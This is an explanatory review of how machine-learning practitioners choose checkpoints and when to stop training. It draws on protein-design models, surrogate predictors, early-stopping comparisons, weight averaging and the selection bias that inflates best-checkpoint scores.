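Rector-Brooks and colleagues chose DISCO's final checkpoint by generating proteins from many checkpoints and looking for the best balance between co-designability and structural diversity. They needed to measure diversity too because a model that produced the same well-folding protein every time would have a co-designability of 100%. Co-designability rose during training, while diversity peaked at around 200,000 steps and then declined, which they took as a sign of overfitting. They chose the checkpoint from step 160,000.

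Going by these trends alone, a checkpoint near step 200,000 should have been better on both measures. But the scores of individual checkpoints probably scatter around the trends, and the best balance depends on how much weight each measure gets. A different checkpoint might also have been best under other generation settings, since the settings strongly affect co-designability.

Learning-rate decay is unlikely to explain the changes, because the rate fell by only 5% every 50,000 steps. Each checkpoint also contained a running average of the weights over roughly the last thousand steps, which removes much of the noise from individual updates.

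An earlier model, GAFL, used a more explicit rule. GAFL generates backbones only, and its developers wanted to avoid checkpoints that scored well by producing too many helices. Late in training they generated 100 proteins from each saved checkpoint and computed

d = |h − h₀| + |s − s₀|

where h and s are the shares of helix and strand in the generated proteins, and h₀ and s₀ are the shares in the training data. They kept the checkpoints with the lowest d, discarded any above 0.2, and chose the most designable of the rest. The first step takes little computation because helices and strands can be read from the coordinates. The second takes much more. For the larger of their two datasets it meant 200 backbones per checkpoint, and so 1,600 structure predictions.

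To find out how much GAFL's new architecture contributed, its developers also retrained FrameFlow, the older model on which they had based it, with the same procedure. On a curated dataset of 3,938 small proteins, the results were:

| Model | Designability |
|---|---|
| FrameFlow, as published | 81.2% |
| FrameFlow, retrained | 88.2% |
| GAFL | 90.5% |

Retraining the old architecture added 7.0 percentage points, and the new architecture added only another 2.3. No run changed only the checkpoint rule, so the whole gain from retraining can't be credited to the choice of checkpoint. The retraining also lasted 6,500 epochs and used minibatch optimal transport, which pairs each random starting point with a suitable training protein.

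The procedure brought no gain on the larger dataset, which has about 25,000 proteins. The published FrameFlow had a designability of 84.6%, and the median of three retrained versions was 84.4%. The worst of the three had only 78.1% even though its checkpoint was chosen the same way, so choosing a checkpoint by its designs doesn't help when a run has no good checkpoint.

The clearest sign of overfitting comes from Cretu and colleagues' experiments with very little data. They trained their model, Zatom-2, on about five million structures of molecules and materials, then on just 2,000 protein domains, which are compact parts of proteins. They compared it with a version that lacked the first stage of training. They also trained an existing design model, RFdiffusion3, from scratch on the same domains.

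Cretu and colleagues periodically generated 96 backbones during training and measured designability, novelty and the number of distinct designs. The two models trained from scratch peaked and then deteriorated more sharply than the pretrained ones, which mostly kept their designability and novelty. The researchers used the checkpoint from step 25,000 for the Zatom-2 without pretraining and from step 30,000 for RFdiffusion3, because later checkpoints would have given worse designs.

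With 96 backbones and designability near 85%, chance alone gives each score a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Scores this precise can reveal a large decline but can't reliably rank neighbouring checkpoints.

### What designability can reward by mistake

A model can get a high designability by generating too many helices. GAFL's developers found that, among checkpoints from the same training runs, those that generated more helices tended to have higher designability. The pattern also appears between models. The table shows results for proteins of 60 to 128 amino acids. In it, d is the sum defined above, calculated here from the average shares in natural proteins of the same lengths.

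| Source | Designability | Helix | Strand | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proteins | – | 36% | 22% | 0 |
| FoldFlow-OT | 99% | 87% | 0% | 0.73 |
| RFdiffusion | 98% | 78% | 7% | 0.57 |
| GAFL | 96% | 49% | 27% | 0.18 |
| FrameDiff | 81% | 39% | 30% | 0.11 |
| Genie | 79% | 66% | 9% | 0.43 |

The model with the highest designability score generated no strands. Someone who needed a protein with a sheet would be better off with GAFL, which scores slightly lower. The link between helix content and designability is weak, since Genie's proteins had far too many helices and low designability. Yim and colleagues also found that the harder they steered towards a low predicted error, the more helical the structures became. Helices may be easier to predict because they depend mostly on amino acids close together in the chain.

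A model can also score well by reproducing proteins it memorised from its training data. Many of these would pass the test because ProteinMPNN and ESMFold handle natural proteins well. Memorising could therefore raise designability while lowering diversity and novelty, the pattern that a decline like DISCO's after step 200,000 would show.

Cretu and colleagues found that a model can score well on designability while producing few novel backbones. They counted a designable backbone as novel if its similarity to every training protein was below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the lengths covered by the training data, 88% of the backbones from Zatom-2 without pretraining on physical forces and energies were designable, but only 11% of those were novel. Adding that pretraining raised designability by about one point and novelty to 17%. On longer proteins, it raised designability from 68% to 75%,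 so a test restricted to the training lengths would have missed most of the gain in designability.

### Designs that exploit a predictor

Designability scores depend on two other networks, and both can be wrong. These errors matter more when researchers search for designs that score well, because the search will also find designs whose scores are too high.

Suppose the true quality of candidate designs is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a network predicts it with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation e. A design with a predicted quality of 3 then has an expected true quality of 3/(1 + e²), which is 2.75 when e is 0.3 but only 0.6 when e is 2. Validation examples usually resemble the training data, where e may well be 0.3, so the validation loss doesn't measure the error on the unfamiliar designs that a search can reach, where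 e may be 2.

*Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in surrogate models, which are networks that predict a laboratory measurement from a sequence. Researchers often use them to compare design methods without doing experiments. One surrogate learned from 260,000 short DNA sequences to predict how many ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, a sequence attracts. It predicted scores of 0.78 for sequences made entirely of the base A and 0.86 for those made entirely of T, though the highest score in the dataset was 0.73. Its validation set was a random 7% of the same dataset, so a low validation error would not have ruled out such mistakes.

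They also used surrogates to rank 12 methods for designing variants of a fluorescent protein. When they retrained one surrogate with five random seeds, three different methods came first. Changing the surrogate's architecture affected the rankings even more. One method ranked last under two surrogates and second under a third.

Surana and colleagues measured the errors directly using DNA sequences of eight bases, for which all 65,536 possibilities have laboratory measurements. They trained a surrogate on 1% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. Its errors were large for the very best and very worst sequences. Designers care most about the best sequences, but these are rare, so errors on them have little effect on the average loss.

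Even when surrogates agree, the designs may be poor. On the ribosome task, BootGen came first with all five seeds, yet fewer than 30% of its sequences passed simple checks, such as whether the proportions of the four bases were within the dataset's range. Surana and colleagues recommend such checks to supplement the surrogate's score. They did not test whether surrogates with lower validation error lead to better designs, so their results show why validation error can mislead but not how often it does.

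Choosing among a few dozen checkpoints is a much weaker search than optimising individual sequences or steering every design towards a low predicted error, so it gives less opportunity to exploit errors in ProteinMPNN or ESMFold. Testing the finished designs with a different structure predictor would help detect this, although predictors trained on the same known proteins may make some of the same mistakes.

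### The link to laboratory results

Some evidence links the computed scores to success in the laboratory. Yang, Barzilay and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which designability correlated with experimental success, and note that no such evidence exists for sequence recovery. Yim and colleagues cite similar evidence for a low predicted alignment error. These correlations justify preferring designability to recovery, but they don't show that choosing a checkpoint with slightly higher designability leads to more working proteins.

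Rector-Brooks and colleagues used DISCO to generate about 10,000 designs for enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. They filtered the designs with two structure predictors and several other checks, then tested the remaining 90 in the laboratory. Because they didn't test any designs that failed the filter, the results don't show how well it predicts success. They also didn't test designs from other checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the checkpoint from step 160,000 was a good choice.

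In one reaction, the best of the 90 designs made 5,170 product molecules per enzyme molecule, compared with 2,490 for an enzyme that earlier researchers had improved by repeated mutation and selection in the laboratory. But the share of designs that did better than a control protein ranged from 2.2% to 66% across the four reactions. Part of this range may be due to the bacteria used in the tests, whose own proteins also drive some of the reactions and can hide a weak design's activity. All four reactions used the same 90 designs, selected by the same filter, so the designs' computed scores could not have predicted which reactions they would be good at.

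## Whether the measure that ends training should also choose the model

DISCO's developers kept a checkpoint from step 160,000 after training well past it, so they decided separately when to end training and which network to keep. A patience rule uses one measure for both decisions. In post-hoc checkpoint selection, a practitioner instead trains for a fixed number of epochs, saves checkpoints during training and chooses the best one afterwards. The practitioner can later correct a bad choice by switching to another checkpoint that is still on disk, but not to one that training ended too early to produce.

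### The same measure under both procedures

Apicella and colleagues compared the two procedures on the same training runs. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet-200, which has 200 classes. Each run minimised one of three losses: cross-entropy (−ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class), PolyLoss (−ln p + 1 − p) or C-Loss, which has an upper limit no matter how confident a mistake is.

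They judged the finished networks by three target metrics: accuracy, macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely predicted and true classes agree. Macro-F1 gives rare classes as much influence as common ones. For each class it computes

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the examples correctly assigned to the class, FP those wrongly assigned to it and FN those it missed. Macro-F1 is the average over the classes.

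Every run continued to its planned end, epoch 20,000 for the tabular data. Apicella and colleagues then used the recorded validation scores to work out where a patience of 20 would have stopped each run. The gap is (m* − m)/m*, where m* is the best test score in the run and m is the test score of the checkpoint kept. For example, keeping a network that scores 0.60 when the best scored 0.80 gives a gap of 0.25.

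The table shows the 95th percentile of the gap for tabular networks trained on cross-entropy, so one run in twenty had a larger gap than the one shown.

| Target metric | Validation measure | Choosing after the full run | Stopping and choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 0.171 | 0.434 |
| Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 0.312 | 0.335 |
| MCC | MCC | 0.107 | 0.324 |
| MCC | Cross-entropy | 0.165 | 0.185 |
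| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.104 | 0.198 |
| Accuracy | Cross-entropy | 0.125 | 0.171 |

When all the checkpoints were available, selecting the model by the target metric worked better than selecting it by cross-entropy. When the same measure was also used to decide when to stop training, cross-entropy worked better for all three target metrics. The gap for macro-F1 rose from 0.171 to 0.434, while the gap for cross-entropy hardly changed.

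The size of this contrast depends on the patience, and 20 epochs is very short in a run of 20,000. A longer patience would probably have narrowed the difference, but Apicella and colleagues tried only one value. The gaps are also somewhat too large, because the best of 20,000 test scores is partly due to luck that no rule could have captured. This affects both procedures equally.

### Why a coarse measure ends training too soon

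Accuracy and macro-F1 change only when a prediction changes from one class to another. The smallest tabular dataset has 1,000 examples, and each run used about 135 of them for validation, so accuracy could change only in steps of about 0.74 percentage points. A network can improve for 20 epochs without getting one more example right, and a patience rule treats an unchanged score as a failure to improve.

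Rare classes make this worse. Suppose 130 of the 135 validation examples belong to a common class and five to a rare one. A network that always predicts the common class has an F1 of 0.98 on that class and zero on the other, so its macro-F1 is 0.49. Over the next 20 epochs, it may raise the probability it gives to the rare class on those five examples from 0.1 to 0.4. Cross-entropy falls steadily, but macro-F1 stays at 0.49, so stopping on macro-F1 ends training just before the network would have started to recognise the rare class.

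A lucky jump in macro-F1 can also stop a run. Once the network gets one rare example right without false alarms, macro-F1 rises to 0.66. If the network gets that example wrong at the next epoch, every later checkpoint has to beat 0.66 to reset the counter, even if the network is improving in other ways. Such jumps matter less when the checkpoint is chosen after a full run, because it has to beat thousands of others and not just the next 20.

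The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes early stopping on accuracy or F1 and relies on patience to keep oscillations in these metrics from ending training too soon. This can work if the patience is long enough, but it requires more computation.

*Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024) describes a version of early stopping that separates the decision to stop from the choice of model. It ends training when a moving average of the validation loss stops improving, then returns the model from the epoch with the lowest unsmoothed loss. A practitioner could go further by using a smooth loss to decide when to stop and the target metric to choose among the saved checkpoints. The results above suggest this would work well, but Apicella and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

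### Where the pattern breaks down

On images, stopping early often made no difference. When models were trained with cross-entropy, choosing the checkpoint by validation cross-entropy left an accuracy gap of 0.183 with or without early stopping, and choosing it by C-Loss left a gap of 0.016 either way. The larger gap therefore came from how cross-entropy ranked the checkpoints, not from when it ended training. One likely reason is overconfidence, which can raise cross-entropy without limit, whereas C-Loss has a maximum.

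Networks trained on C-Loss did much worse under early stopping. On images, the gap was 0.037 when macro-F1 chose the checkpoint after the full run, but 0.972 when macro-F1 also ended training. A network with a gap that large scores less than 3% of the best score in its run, so training must have stopped almost as soon as it began. Yet for accuracy and MCC on the same networks, the target metric was still the best of the four stopping signals that Apicella and colleagues compared.

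On the tabular data, the safest stopping signal for macro-F1 and MCC was the loss used for training. Training directly reduces that loss, so it probably improves often enough to keep resetting the patience counter. For accuracy, C-Loss was the safest signal with all three training losses, although some differences were small.

Stopping early gave a smaller gap than choosing a model after the full run in only two of the 72 combinations of data, training loss, metric and validation measure. Both used C-Loss as the validation measure for tabular networks judged on accuracy. In the one trained with cross-entropy, the gap was 0.193 after the full run and 0.163 with early stopping. If a measure misranks late checkpoints, stopping early leaves fewer bad ones that could be chosen.

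### When the best checkpoint changes after training

Practitioners often modify a network after training, and the checkpoint that was best before the change may not be best after it. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) studied three such changes: temperature scaling, ensembling, and weight averaging, which replaces the weights of several checkpoints from one run with their mean.

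They compared two ways of choosing when to stop. Practitioners usually pick the best epoch of each run and then apply the modifications. The alternative is to apply the modifications at every epoch and then pick the epoch with the best result. They trained eight networks on each dataset, averaged the weights within each run from the first epoch up to the chosen one, and combined the eight results into a rescaled ensemble. The table gives the ensemble's test error.

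| Data | Single network | Epoch chosen before modification | Epoch chosen after modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 9.8% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 17% of labels wrong | 28.6% | 24.8% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% of labels wrong | 46.8% | 44.3% | 42.9% |
| Satellite images | 43.2% | 38.0% | 34.9% |
| Satellite images unlike the training set | 49.3% | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| Reddit discussion threads | 51.8% | 50.3% | 51.3% |

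Human annotators produced the wrong labels on CIFAR-10, and the validation and test labels had the same kinds of error. On the original labels, choosing the epoch after modifying the networks, rather than before, hardly mattered. On the satellite images, it removed another three percentage points of error and changed the choice of epoch completely. A single network had its lowest test loss, 1.58, at epoch 2, and its loss had risen to 2.83 by epoch 50. After modification, the networks from epoch 50 had a lower loss (1.31) than those from epoch 2 (1.49). A patience rule applied to single networks would have ended training dozens of epochs too soon.

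Ranjan and colleagues attribute the reversal to how networks learn wrong labels. On the CIFAR-10 labels with the most errors, predictions for mislabelled training images changed class between epochs about twice as often as predictions for correctly labelled ones. Averaging cancels much of this instability, so the modified network still benefits from further training on the correct labels but avoids much of the harm from the wrong ones. They expect little reversal when the data are clean or plentiful, or when regularisation is strong. The Reddit result shows that their order of steps can also do slightly worse.

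They found the same effect when they fine-tuned LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on chat conversations. The ensemble predicted the wrong next token 30.2% of the time when they chose the epoch before combining the models, and 28.9% when they chose it afterward.

Later work supports the result for ensembles. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, trained ensembles of four or eight networks to classify images, molecules, table rows and news articles. In one version, each network stopped when its own validation loss had not improved for ten epochs. In the other, all the networks stopped together when the loss of their averaged prediction met the same condition. The second version trained for longer and gave ensembles with lower loss and fewer errors, although the individual networks generally had a higher loss.

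### What weight averaging can replace

Weight averaging works partly because it reduces the scatter that a high learning rate causes. In the quadratic model of the noise floor, the mean of K checkpoints has 1/K of the variance of a single checkpoint, and therefore 1/K of the excess loss, if the checkpoints are far enough apart in training for their errors to be independent. Averaging ten checkpoints at a learning rate of 0.1 would reduce the floor from 0.105 to 0.0105, nearly the same as cutting the rate to 0.01.

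*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested weight averaging on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. Networks with averaged weights reached a preset validation score in 78% of the usual number of steps on average, and the whole set of tasks took about 15% fewer GPU-hours. The averaged weights performed much like those from a run with a faster learning-rate decay. By the end of training, the learning rate had fully decayed, and averaging improved the final scores only slightly. Averaging could not fully replace the decay, and the best results came from using both.

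The best window for averaging was about 1% of the training run, but Ranjan and colleagues averaged every epoch from the start. The difference may come from the data, since a longer average suppresses more of the noise from wrong labels but also includes older, weaker weights. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) also found that averaging largely prevented networks from memorising wrong labels. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a running average requires keeping only two copies of the model in memory, the current weights and the averaged ones.

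Someone who will use averaged weights should compute the validation measure on the average, not on the latest checkpoint. Ranjan and colleagues found that curves for averaged weights were much smoother, and smoother curves also make automatic stopping more reliable.

### How luck inflates the best score

Saving more checkpoints improves the chance of finding a good one, but also makes it more likely that the top score is partly luck. With n validation items and a true accuracy of a, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n). For 1,000 items and 90% accuracy, that is 0.95 percentage points. If 100 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 90% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 2.5 standard errors too high, or 92.4%.

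Checkpoints from one run tend to get the same items wrong, so their scores are not independent. Suppose that, for any two checkpoints, there are 40 of the 1,000 items that only one of them gets right. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then √40/1000, or 0.63 points, and the best of 100 equally good checkpoints looks about 1.1 points better than it is. That is still more than many of the improvements that researchers report.

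The validation score of a single model fixed in advance has no selection bias, as *BRIDGE* (2026) explains. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) shows that the bias grows with the number of candidates. It matters less when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, and *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) concludes that it is mainly a problem of small samples. The simplest remedy is a separate test set, used only once.

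Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured how much a checkpoint's score is inflated on the data used to choose it. They studied networks that infer people's emotions from electrical activity on the scalp. For each person and recording session, they set aside two groups of three film clips, chose a checkpoint on one group and scored it on the other. When they chose from 80 checkpoints instead of five, the score on the clips used for choosing rose by 6.2 percentage points. The score on the other clips changed by −1.2 points, which is within the range of chance, so all of the apparent gain was luck on the three clips used for choosing.

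In a second experiment, Suo and colleagues trained on one session and chose the checkpoint on clips from another. Across three datasets, choosing from 80 checkpoints raised the score by 8 to 9 points on the clips used for choosing and by 3 to 4 points on other clips from the same session, so part of the gain was real. The networks had not trained on that session, so the choice probably favoured checkpoints that happened to suit it. When they used a third session for choosing, the extra checkpoints brought no clear gain.

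Researchers who choose checkpoints on the test set can't tell these two cases apart. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examined the code of published systems that detect intruders from records of computer activity, and found four that used test labels to select what they reported. The choice of checkpoint also affected the comparison between designs. Networks that use the connections between programs and files had a large lead over simpler linear ones when the lowest validation loss chose the checkpoint. The lead was much smaller when every network kept its last checkpoint, partly because six of the ten linear networks had reached their lowest validation loss after one pass through the data.

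When the aim is to compare models rather than choose a checkpoint to use, averaging each model's scores over several checkpoints reduces noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested this on language models and found that, on 28 of 30 tasks, averaging improved predictions of which model would do better.

### Whether choosing beats keeping the last checkpoint

The simplest rule is to keep the final network. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested how hard it is to improve on that rule. They fine-tuned language models on small sets of mathematical or common-sense questions, for a number of steps fixed in advance, and saved 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. In a typical run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

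The table shows how much more accurate the chosen checkpoint was than the final one on separate test questions, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| How they chose | Mathematics, 60 runs | Common sense, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| Most correct validation answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement with other checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

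Choosing a checkpoint by loss gave worse results than keeping the final one. Choosing by the target metric worked better than choosing by loss but showed no clear advantage over keeping the final checkpoint, even with about 300 validation examples for mathematics and 1,024 for common sense. The third rule, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, keeps the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints.

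These were short runs, and the final checkpoint would be a much worse choice after severe overfitting, as in adversarial training without early stopping. The results still show that a rule can choose better checkpoints than validation loss does and not be worth using. Anyone who proposes a way to choose checkpoints should compare it with keeping the last one.

### What practitioner guides advise

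Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* recommends training for a fixed number of steps, keeping the best few checkpoints along the way, and choosing the model from them afterwards. It describes early stopping as "usually not necessary" with this setup.

The number of training steps can be adjusted between sets of experiments. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* suggests using the same number for every run in a set, then plotting where the best checkpoints fell. If they always came in the first 10% of training, later runs can be far shorter. If they consistently came in the last 25%, longer runs with a retuned learning-rate decay may help. To choose the initial number, the guide suggests training at several constant learning rates without augmentation or regularisation, and starting with the fewest steps any run needs to fit the training set perfectly.

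The guide also holds that evaluation metrics should never get worse with longer training if the practitioner saves checkpoints often and chooses the best afterwards. This is almost guaranteed for the validation score if the learning-rate schedule stays the same, because a longer run only adds checkpoints to choose from. The test score can still fall if the choice is noisy or the measure is poor, as with the two C-Loss cases above. Google warns that repeated evaluation can overfit the validation set, but considers this rarely a concern in practice. That view is reasonable for validation sets with many thousands of examples, but not for a validation set of three film clips.

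### Comparing the costs

Choosing the model after full training takes more computation than stopping early, and the difference grows the earlier the best checkpoint comes. Suppose a practitioner compares 50 settings for up to 200 epochs each. Full runs take 10,000 epochs in total. If the validation measure is usually best around epoch 50, a patience of 20 ends each run at about epoch 70, for a total of 3,500. Retraining the five most promising settings for all 200 epochs brings the total to 4,500, still less than half of what full runs take. The risk is that early stopping discards settings that improve slowly at first, such as those with strong weight decay.

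The trade-off that Prechelt found between training time and quality also appears in *Statistically Significant Stopping of Neural Network Training* (2021), which proposed a statistical test for whether accuracy has stopped improving. The test ended training in at most 77% of the steps that most of the common rules needed, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Two rules stopped sooner, but their networks were 2% to 4% less accurate.

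Storage also limits how many checkpoints a practitioner can keep to compare after training. A model with 1 billion weights takes 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100 checkpoints take 200 gigabytes. Keeping only the few best saves space, but it restricts the final choice to checkpoints that scored well on the measure used during training. If the target metric is too slow to compute during training, as designability often is, saving checkpoints at regular intervals is safer than keeping only those with the lowest loss.

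When a single run takes weeks on many processors, it is impractical to do a full run for every setting. Google recommends trying many settings in short runs, perhaps a tenth of the final length, and then training very few models for the full time. It warns that the best learning-rate schedule for short runs is unlikely to carry over to long ones. In the long runs, the loss is often still falling when the compute budget runs out, so a patience rule would save no computation, and the last checkpoint after the learning-rate decay is usually a sensible one to keep.
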